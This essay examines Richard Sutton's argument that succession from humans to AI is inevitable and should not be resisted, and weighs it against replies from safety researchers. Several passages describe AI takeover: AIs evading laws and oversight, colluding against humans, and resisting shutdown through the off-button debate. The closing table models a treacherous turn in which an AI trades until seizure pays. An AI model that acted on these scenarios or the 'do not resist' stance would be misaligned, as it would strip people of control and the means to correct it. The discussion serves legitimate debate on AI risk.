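# Richard Sutton's case for AI succession as natural and inevitable

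## Who Richard Sutton is and what he has said about succession

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, one of the main branches of AI research. He uses the term "AI succession" for the passing of power and resources from ordinary humans to augmented humans, whose abilities technology has raised, and then to artificial intelligences. He holds that succession will happen, that people should welcome it, and that it is the next large step in the development of the universe. Most AI safety researchers hope instead that humans will keep control of the systems they build, or at least achieve alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value.

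Sutton earned his doctorate in 1984 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto. The two went on to develop much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. They wrote a widely used textbook on it and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

In *Creating Human-level AI*, a January 2015 talk, Sutton explained how such an agent works. It observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. It tries to find a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, that earns the most reward in the long run. Since an unpleasant action now may lead to more reward later, the agent also learns a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from each state. Temporal-difference learning, the method most closely associated with Sutton, adjusts each prediction using the next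 one. If things look better a step later than the agent expected, it raises its estimate for the state it just left. The agent can therefore learn without anyone supplying the right answer. Sutton gave this autonomy as one reason the approach matters, and it helps explain why he has in mind an agent pursuing its own goal when he talks about AI's future.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the short essay for which he is best known outside his specialism, Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a subject gain only in the short term. He is also a persistent critic of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, because they learn from human text. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed a video of an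 infant crawling about and examining toys at a lecture in Singapore to argue that the models, unlike the child, cannot get new knowledge from experience.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's start-up, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the goal as an agent that keeps learning while it runs and draws only about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders criticized the industry's habit of training models on machine-made text, calling synthetic data "a big mistake".

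Sutton's view of succession does not depend on these technical opinions. It requires somebody to build superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but it does not matter whose methods they use. Sutton himself separates the two. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him in 2025 on what very capable AIs would do, he dismissed the bitter lesson as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years.

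### The record from 2015 to 2026

Sutton first stated his case in full in a January 2015 talk at a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. On whether human-level AI would eventually arrive, he said "Very probably, say 90%", the main exception being that humanity might destroy itself first. He put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with 10% for never. In the last part of the talk, titled "The hard problem: Sharing power", he argued that AIs would not all be under human control and would compete and cooperate with people much as other people do, so society needed legal, political and cultural arrangements to make that go well. He also compared attempts at permanent control to slavery. He then predicted, "Inevitably, conventional humans will be less important", but gave no probability for this.

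Sutton's talks over the next several years were mostly technical. He returned to succession in 2023, when he gave three talks on it within six weeks.

The first, "AI Narratives", was a keynote on 26 May at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Edmonton. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports that he separated Tool AI, which is powerful only when a person uses it, from Agent AI, which learns and adapts from experience. He denied that a tool could turn into an agent by accident, and suggested that fears of human extinction were unfounded. He said the future would not be a utopia but would hold "mostly good things". According to a Korean blog post, *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, he traced the fear to a pattern in human history, in which strong tribes enslaved or slaughtered weak ones and any meeting with strangers was dangerous.

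On 21 June he spoke in Toronto on "AI Alignment and Decentralization" and challenged the premise of alignment itself. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account for the institute that hosted the event, he asked who has the authority to define an AI's goals and called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best. He said some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He thought it inevitable that people would augment themselves with technology, and he warned that AIs held in an inferior position might one day assert themselves as humanity's "successors". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, agreed with much of this but objected to picturing intelligence in terms of dominance. Sutton replied that avoiding dominance was the purpose of his thinking.

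The third talk, "AI Succession", was a keynote for the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 7 July, and Sutton posted the slides and video on his website. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted two of Sutton's lines from that month that have been associated with him ever since: that AI "could displace us from existence", and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton borrowed the first from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose charts of rising computer power he had already shown in Puerto Rico. In his book *Robot*, Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's progeny and thought that people should help them along and eventually bow out. Sutton says only that displacement "could" happen, but he advises against resisting succession without any such qualification. Most of his critics focus on whether that advice would still be sound if AI did displace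 humanity.

In August 2024 Sutton discussed the same ideas in an interview with Daniel Faggella, a podcaster who argues that humanity should aim to leave a worthy successor. The Turing Award then brought him larger audiences. His first big public presentation after the award, at Upper Bound in 2025, was Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a title that joined his technical programme to his view of history. (Amii is the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where he is chief scientific adviser.) The age of design is his name for a period in which the most notable things, including minds, are designed rather than replicated, and the phrase had already appeared on the Puerto Rico slides. In September 2025 he returned to Shanghai for a technology conference on the Bund. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him there calling the fear of AI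 exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it".

Sutton gave the clearest short version of his case in the Patel interview of the same month. He made a four-part argument that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and encouraged people to think positively about it. He acknowledged that the outcomes might be good, less good or bad.

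Sutton used stronger language at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2026. In his abstract, *The future of AI*, he presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also calls for decentralised cooperation, the order he prefers, in which many agents have different goals and no central controller. That May he lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on superintelligence and the architecture he thinks could produce it. The student newspaper, The Tech, covered the lecture in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

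Sutton appears to have published no essay-length defence of any of this. He has made his case in talks, slides, abstracts, posts and interviews, often spending only part of the time on succession. In his interview with Patel, it took up about the last twelve minutes of more than an hour. The closest thing in a formal document is a sentence in the Alberta Plan, his research programme, quoted by Taproot Edmonton. In it, he and his colleagues said they were convinced that "more far-sighted and complex intelligence will overall be good for the world". They gave no argument for this. This makes the view hard to judge, because a slide can state a conclusion without its premises, and a speaker answering questions can shift the meaning of a word without noticing, as happens most with "succession".

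### Three things succession can mean

Humans might change themselves until their descendants are no longer human, stay much as they are but lose their leading place, or die out. Evidence for one of these outcomes need not be evidence for another, and a person could reasonably welcome the first, tolerate the second and be appalled by the third.

Sutton has long been interested in humans transforming themselves. In December 2013 he gave a class on the singularity and the prospects for digital immortality. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports that in April of that year he urged his province to pursue an understanding of intelligence good enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". By 2023 he was calling augmentation inevitable. But in the prediction he gave to Patel, the successors are digital intelligence *or* augmented humans, and the difference matters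 a great deal. If anyone who wished could become a successor, succession might feel to the people living through it like a long run of improvements in medicine and technology. If the successors were all machines, or machines and a few rich people, nearly everyone alive would see others overtake them. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable covers both cases, and he does not choose between them.

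Sutton plainly predicts that humans will lose first place. He did so in 2015, in the line about conventional humans, and again in 2025, when the last of his four steps was that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He also accepts this loss. The first piece of advice on his closing slide in Puerto Rico was "Lose your sense of entitlement", and a decade later he was still warning Patel against the feeling that humans should always have things their way because they were here first.

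Sutton's view of extinction is less clear. In May 2023 he reassured people about it, but in July he quoted Moravec on displacement from existence. He had spoken more starkly in a 2015 talk. Jacobin reports that he asked his listeners to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". The question is not on the Puerto Rico slides. He gave at least one other talk on the future of AI that year, so it may come from there, or he may have asked it in Puerto Rico without putting it on a slide. He told Lovely, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," and said that human understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

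Taken together, these statements imply that if humans died out, the loss would be bearable so long as minds descended from theirs carried on. They don't predict that humans will die out. Most people would not go even that far, and the remark to Lovely leaves open how biological humans would disappear. People might stop having children, convert themselves one by one into something more durable, or be killed, which is the possibility the 2015 question is about. These outcomes would be very different for the people alive at the time.

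Ten years later Sutton added a condition that would exclude it. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. It is important, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. The four steps don't mention consent, so if they are sound, their conclusion holds whether or not anybody agrees to it. Voluntariness is therefore only Sutton's hope for how succession happens. He has not explained what should follow if the successors do not share that hope, or whether resistance would then be justified.

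He also told Patel that people can choose whether to count AIs as part of humanity. If they do, humanity cannot die out while its AIs flourish, and talk of extinction is a kind of mistake. This may be a perfectly good way to use the word "humanity", but the prospects of biological people are the same under either definition. Some of the calm in Sutton's remarks about extinction seems to come from switching between the two definitions.

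### Is Sutton a successionist?

Critics and observers call views like Sutton's "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published in October, starts from the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres thinks the label does harm because it picks out one faction while a larger one escapes notice. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea that separate machines should displace humans, but want transformed humans, enhanced or uploaded into computers, to replace the present species. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of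 Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

The first half of this objection is better supported than the second. Torres uses quotations to show that influential people are interested in becoming something more than human, but infers that the old species would then disappear. Torres reasons that unenhanced people would be useless to their successors and would use up resources, so no one would have a reason to keep them. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never publicly endorse such an outcome and that some people hope for coexistence, but finds that hope wholly implausible. One can doubt the inference and still accept the narrower point that "successionism" is a poor name for the whole range of people who expect or want something to replace present-day humans.

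Sutton only partly fits Torres's description of AI successionists as people who want new, autonomous machines with no evolutionary tie to humanity. Much of what he says about designed minds matches it, but in his prediction to Patel he also named augmented humans as heirs. Either machines or augmented humans would satisfy the four steps behind that prediction.

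## The four-step argument that succession is inevitable

When Patel raised the subject in September 2025, Sutton took about a minute and a half to explain why he thinks succession will happen:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
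4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

In Sutton's argument, the lack of agreement means nobody will prevent the other steps, in which research produces superintelligence and superintelligence brings power. Sutton called the four steps "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them all. Sutton gave hardly any reasons for them in the interview. Most of his reasons are on his 2015 slides, where he was less certain.

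### How sure Sutton is, and how soon he expects it

In 2015, Sutton put the odds of human-level AI at 90% overall and 50% by 2040. He reasoned that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually reverse-engineer them. Researchers will then improve on the design, because they have materials that evolution lacked and can make large changes, whereas evolution has to proceed in small steps. Each improvement is worth money, so he thought it unlikely that anyone could forbid the work, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors".

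One forecast in that talk can already be checked. Sutton extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that a machine would become world champion in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016.

His estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have changed much less than the field has. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, might need 5, 10 or even 20 more years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). That means 2031 to 2046, which includes the 2040 midpoint he had given eleven years earlier.

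This is probably because he does not expect language models to be the route. He told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that without a goal they cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. Patel objected that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics consists of computing the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. His own proposal, OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), is a design in which an agent sets itself subproblems, learns a skill for solving each one, and uses those skills to plan in large jumps. He admitted in Shanghai that it was not yet possible to build.

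Sutton's timeline may again be too slow. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. If systems descended from language models reach superintelligence first, researchers will have built it without finding out how intelligence works. The safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) noted in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people in the field used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them, because the models pick up skills their makers did not foresee. This would not refute Sutton's forecast, but people would have less say over what sort of successor they were making.

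The steps are also less certain together than individually. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 0.9 chance of working out intelligence, a 0.9 chance of then going on to superintelligence, and that superintelligence then has a 0.9 chance of gaining power. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, one would have to be more than 98% sure of each step. In 2015, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI alone at 90%. He may have become more confident since, but "inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that also depends on the two later steps.

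### Could people agree to stop it?

Sutton is right that no world government exists, but his conclusion requires the stronger claim that the governments and companies able to block superintelligence will never agree to do it. People often agree about a single danger while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Hendrycks points to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on outer space, and says that cooperation against nuclear proliferation stopped several countries from developing a bomb.

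Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the best answer to such examples in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, even if some people hold back. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day, and ten years later two men on different continents found the same way to smelt aluminium. In their view, societies give up a technology easily only if something else can do the same job. The United States could nearly abandon nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. They admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that one generation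 of restraint is weak evidence. Advanced AI would bring enormous benefits quickly, so they expect efforts to prevent it to fail.

This is a good reason to think a ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep than a ban on cloning. But nuclear weapons fit the argument poorly, because most of the countries that could have built a bomb have not, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

Sutton's phrase "over time" strengthens his argument more. A ban has to hold in every decade, because its opponents need to break it only once. If a ban had a 10% chance of failing in each decade (also an invented figure), it would have about a 35% chance of lasting a century. But people might use a delay that long to learn how to make the eventual outcome better.

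Events in 2026 so far favour Sutton. In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States and China agreed the same month to hold regular talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither agreement limits how capable a system anyone may build. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

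Some people want such limits. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for an outright ban. Amodei of Anthropic proposes a milder plan in which outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He has committed his company only to the evaluators, and says some of the coordination between companies would need government help because it is legally difficult. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

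Sutton opposes these efforts. In his Singapore lecture, NUS News reports, he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control", which he thinks would produce authoritarian power or a stifling bureaucracy. He may be right about the danger, but he is both predicting a lack of central authority and campaigning for it. If enough people took his advice, their choice would make the first step of his argument more likely to hold.

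Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, makes a more general objection in his reply to the Mechanize essay. He says that complete technological determinism leaves out agency, including the possibility that people will get better at large-scale coordination. He thinks humanity, though not well coordinated today, is moving towards more deliberate action, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among the technologies open to it. This change may come too slowly, since international institutions have taken generations to grow and Sutton's own dates leave perhaps twenty years or fewer. Kulveit describes the situation as a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines to replace human labour.

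Coordination can be useful without a permanent ban. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the same essay, Drago defends "differential" development, which means trying to influence which technologies arrive first. If defensive tools, or AIs that strengthen people's position, came before AIs that could replace people, succession might begin under very different conditions.

### Does intelligence bring power?

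The last step links intelligence to power, and that link is looser among humans than between humans and other species. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival depends on us because we are more intelligent, which may make this step look like the most obvious of the four. Among humans, the most intelligent people seldom govern, and those who do govern rely on offices, property rights and armies, which work only as long as other people go along with them.

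Sutton's definition of intelligence makes the step look easier than it is. He takes it from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A being that is extremely good at achieving its goals will almost by definition get the resources it wants, but the definition covers only the computational part of that ability. An AI could plan brilliantly and still have no body, bank account or legal right to sign a contract.

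Institutions can withhold power from AIs. After the Shenzhen summit, the US Treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries kept to this, it would deny AIs one very important kind of power, however intelligent they became.

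Hendrycks explains why they might not keep to it. He imagines commanders who may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons, because holding them back while the enemy does not would mean certain defeat. He thinks competition will have the same effect throughout the economy, through a form of natural selection. Selection needs only variants that differ, keep some traits from one generation to the next, and spread at different rates, and AIs will meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Over many generations, which for software might take minutes, the AIs that look after their own survival and influence will spread.

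Hendrycks agrees with Sutton that AIs are likely to outcompete people if nobody intervenes, but he concludes that people should intervene. He names Sutton among the technologists whose views he finds "deeply alarming", and says that many of them confuse evolution with progress. He calls for more safety research, no legal rights for AIs over the next several decades, and unprecedented cooperation between countries to reduce the pressure to compete.

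He also borrows an idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together to stop the strongest from becoming tyrants. A coalition of AIs and people might restrain a dangerous AI in the same way. Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, that its AI members might collude against the humans, and that humans would have little to offer the AIs in return for their help.

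*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar forecast without assuming that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AIs do the work, generate the tax revenue and run the security forces, people lose all of that leverage. The paper compares the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

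In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the harsher one, AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Nobody has to intend either outcome. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. Using one institution to correct another may also backfire. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state as it stops relying on them.

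Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AIs' ownership of assets and taxing AI revenues. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that hold back may lose influence to those that do not. They say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

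*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of a group of scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Whether anyone can interrupt that progress is part of the dispute, so *Gradual Disempowerment* is not independent evidence that succession is inevitable. It is better evidence about how power would move. On its account, intelligence does not bring power by itself. People hand power over because they fear rivals who do the same, and they might stop if they could trust those rivals to stop too. Sutton's claim about power therefore depends heavily on his claim that humanity cannot coordinate, and if the claim about coordination fails, the claim about power probably does too.

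### From "inevitable" to "do not resist"

Sutton goes straight from the forecast to advising people to embrace succession and not resist it. In the 2026 abstract, he connects the two only with the words "in which case".

A forecast alone does not determine how people should act. Everybody will die, but people still go to the doctor because they care when and how. To get from "succession will happen" to "do not resist it", Sutton needs to add the premise that resistance would either change nothing important or do more harm than good.

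Resistance would probably make an important difference, because even if succession is certain to come eventually, its date may not be fixed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Hendrycks makes the same point on the cosmic scale that Sutton likes. He says that, at the very worst, slower development would lose us a few colonised galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

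The terms of succession may be open too. In 2015 Sutton called for arrangements to make the sharing of power go well, which would have been pointless if the outcome were already fixed. The kind of successor is also unsettled, since his conclusion allows for machines or augmented humans and doesn't specify what either would value. Patel made this point to him by analogy, saying that a Russian who wanted change in the last years of the tsars would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer.

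Sutton largely concedes the point when he grants that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Someone who accepts every step of the argument still has reason to resist those outcomes, and delay, regulation or refusing to build certain systems might all be sensible ways to do so.

The idea that resistance would do more harm than good is closer to what Sutton seems to believe. He told Patel that people have limited control over the long-term future, that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and that competing plans for the whole world lead to conflict. This is a serious worry, and he also has moral reasons for sharing power. But it is separate from the argument for inevitability, and would be just as strong if succession were merely likely.

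Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable and that its benefits, including cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, outweigh its costs. They conclude from these two claims together that people should speed it up. Other determinists fear the same future. *Water above the ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, gives technological determinism as the reason for concern. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' labour, the citizens will have to rely on the kindness of their rulers.

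Some employees of AI companies also think succession is inevitable but don't welcome it. The essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". His greatest fear was that everyone might die. He is only one anonymous man, but Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for just three weeks, found that this way of thinking was not unusual there. His view matters more than most people's because he works at one of the few companies that could slow the work down. If many of his colleagues share it, a slowdown becomes less likely.

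## Whether succession should be welcomed: Sutton's moral case and the safety researchers' replies

Sutton welcomes succession mostly for reasons of fairness. He thinks people who insist on permanent control over minds as capable as their own would be acting like slave owners or bad parents, and that free agents with different goals can usually find a way to live together.

### Slaves and adversaries

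In his 2015 slides, Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop "if not for coercion, force, chains". He accused many of the people in the room of trying to make slavery work. He thought this was morally wrong and would also fail: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries."

Unlike the moral objection, the practical one doesn't depend on AIs having interests that count morally. An AI with a goal has a reason to get around anyone who keeps blocking it, even if it has no feelings.

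Steven Byrnes, who works full time on alignment for reinforcement-learning agents, agrees with the practical objection. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) says it is a bad plan to let an AI have dangerous motives and rely on people to unplug it if it tries to act on them, because this pits people against hostile agents that keep getting more competent. He also uses the same comparison, remarking that a slave owner can make a lot of money until the slaves revolt.

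Byrnes concludes that people should build an AI that isn't hostile in the first place. An AI that wanted to help people would not be working against its will, and nobody would need to restrain it, so it would not be a slave by Sutton's definition.

Sutton could not easily answer that the designers had overridden what the AI really wanted, because in reinforcement learning the designers choose the reward, and before they do so the agent has no will to override. Sutton and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, even propose a way of choosing it in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter that Byrnes quotes at length. They want an AI that "can be steered reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours". A neural network would turn the user's request into a reward. For someone who wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback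 would correct it over time. The resulting AI would be a servant, though a willing one. Perhaps Sutton has different machines in mind, since in Toronto he wanted to treat only some AIs as citizens, but he has not explained how to tell which ones.

This reply doesn't fully answer the worry about slavery. Byrnes says nobody yet has a plan for making such agents care about people. If a company tries and partly fails, it will have an AI with its own goals, which it will then retrain, confine or switch off against the AI's will. If the AI has interests that matter morally, Sutton's comparison to slavery fits its situation very well.

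Complete success might not settle the matter either. A person raised from birth to be content in bondage would still be wronged, so contentment alone doesn't show that the treatment is acceptable. One could answer that the upbringing suppressed interests the person already had, whereas a newly designed AI has none to suppress. That answer is weaker if the AI later develops interests its makers did not plan, as an agent that never stops learning might.

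But even a strong case for treating AIs well doesn't justify giving them power. Sutton told people on a slide to include AIs in their "circle of empathy", but people already include animals and small children in theirs without letting them govern. Not building a superintelligence is also the surest way to avoid enslaving one.

### Children and off-buttons

Sutton also makes a gentler argument, comparing AIs to children. In 2025 he asked David A. Price, who was writing an essay for the Wall Street Journal, whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. He said in the extracts reprinted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that much of the discussion about AI assumes people want to be able to control it. He told Patel that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. He found it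 curious that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

Sutton's moral case is partly right. Decent parents don't plan every detail of their children's lives, and each generation leaves the world to people whose values it would find odd.

The button is a poor test of the comparison between AIs and children. Switching off a child means killing it, whereas an AI's makers might pause it and later restart it from a saved copy. Parents also restrain small children near roads, and societies lock up dangerous adults. More importantly, parents can be relaxed because no child is likely to kill everyone, and few parents would think that loving a child obliged them to let it kill the rest of the family. When Price asked about AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

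Patel objected that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human too, he said, and people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He added that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks things are "pretty bad".

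Neither reply really answers the objection. People with little influence can still lose what they have, including the leverage that comes from governments and employers needing them. Bad conditions today are a reason to want some change, but they do not show that a particular change would be an improvement. Patel made this point with the comparison to Russia before the revolution.

Patel then took up the comparison with children. He said it would be wrong for parents to decide that their son must become president and their daughter must run Intel, but that parents do try to teach their children good values so that they'll behave decently if they ever gain power. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from educating their children. He argued that an AI could likewise learn to be honest and to refuse harmful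 requests before anyone had settled what true morality is.

Sutton restated Patel's modest version of alignment as teaching children general principles, added his condition that change should be voluntary, and said, "That's all good." He then predicted that the children would still develop values that seemed strange to their parents. By this point the two men hardly disagree about the aim, because what Patel proposes is close to what Sutton accepts as good parenting.

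They might still disagree about how hard it is to achieve. Byrnes thinks a good upbringing works because more than 95% of people are born with social drives that make them care about others and want to fit in. Without those drives, he says, teaching people empathy tends to make them better at faking it, and he cites psychologists who tried this with sociopaths. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would have only the drives its reward gave it, and nobody knows how the human brain produces social drives.

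If somebody did find out, Byrnes suggested in the comments under his essay, people might trust such an AI much as they trust the next generation, without knowing where it will end up. A reader replied that trusting the next generation has been safe only because it couldn't do anything irreversible, so later people could repair its mistakes. Advanced AI might make it possible to fix one set of values permanently or damage the biosphere beyond repair. Byrnes conceded that relying on one such AI would create a single point of failure for the whole future, and defended it only as perhaps the least bad option. He would reluctantly trust an AI as a parent trusts a child, but only if it had something like a child's nature.

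### Cooperation without a controller

In Toronto, according to Rifat, Sutton argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so humans and AIs need not be perfectly aligned. In Shanghai in 2025, he proposed decentralised cooperation as an alternative to a common purpose and said it could help both AIs and humans flourish, the Shanghai Municipal Government reports. In Singapore that June, he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News.

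Sutton is right to worry about who would control AI. An AI that perfectly obeyed one company or government would give its owner enormous power, and a technical solution to alignment would not prevent that. In Toronto, Agüera y Arcas agreed with him that settling who gets to decide which values AIs follow is a considerable challenge.

But Sutton uses "centralised control" broadly. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* lists his examples as calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He compared these to tariffs and restrictions on speech. Requiring companies to test an AI before releasing it could still leave them free to pursue their own goals, just as requiring cars to have working brakes leaves carmakers and drivers free to pursue theirs. Cooperation between strangers usually depends on such rules and courts to enforce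 them, and in 2015 Sutton himself asked for legal and political mechanisms to make coexistence work.

Sutton also thinks calls for control come from fear. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he pointed out that the AIs people worry about "don't even exist yet", and asked whether the threat was a property of the AIs or something people were projecting onto an unfamiliar other. Byrnes replies that Sutton himself predicts what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way. Some of the fear may well be prejudice, but the AIs could still be dangerous.

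Agüera y Arcas argued from history on Sutton's side, saying there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. That could be true only of deliberate extermination. People have driven many species extinct by hunting them or taking over their habitat, usually without wanting them gone.

Byrnes prefers the example of Europeans in the Americas. They could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. Many Native Americans helped the Europeans or allied with them, and the Europeans later broke the treaties. The example is more worrying because the two sides did not differ in intelligence, and a difference in power was enough.

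The podcaster Liron Shapira replied to Sutton's interview with Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, in *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (2024). He discussed cooperation and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop.

Suppose everything people own is worth 100 to an AI. The AI can trade with them or try to seize it all. An attempt at seizure has some chance of success, and the AI loses something by trying, whether or not it succeeds.

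| Stage | Gain from trade | Chance that seizure succeeds | Cost of seizure | Expected gain from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 40% | 40 | 0.4 × 100 − 40 = 0 |
| Later | 30 | 90% | 10 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 |
| Much later | 5 | 99% | 1 | 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 |

At the early stage, the AI trades. Later, trade is worth as much to it as before, but seizure is worth more. In the last row, the AI can make nearly everything itself, so people have little to offer.

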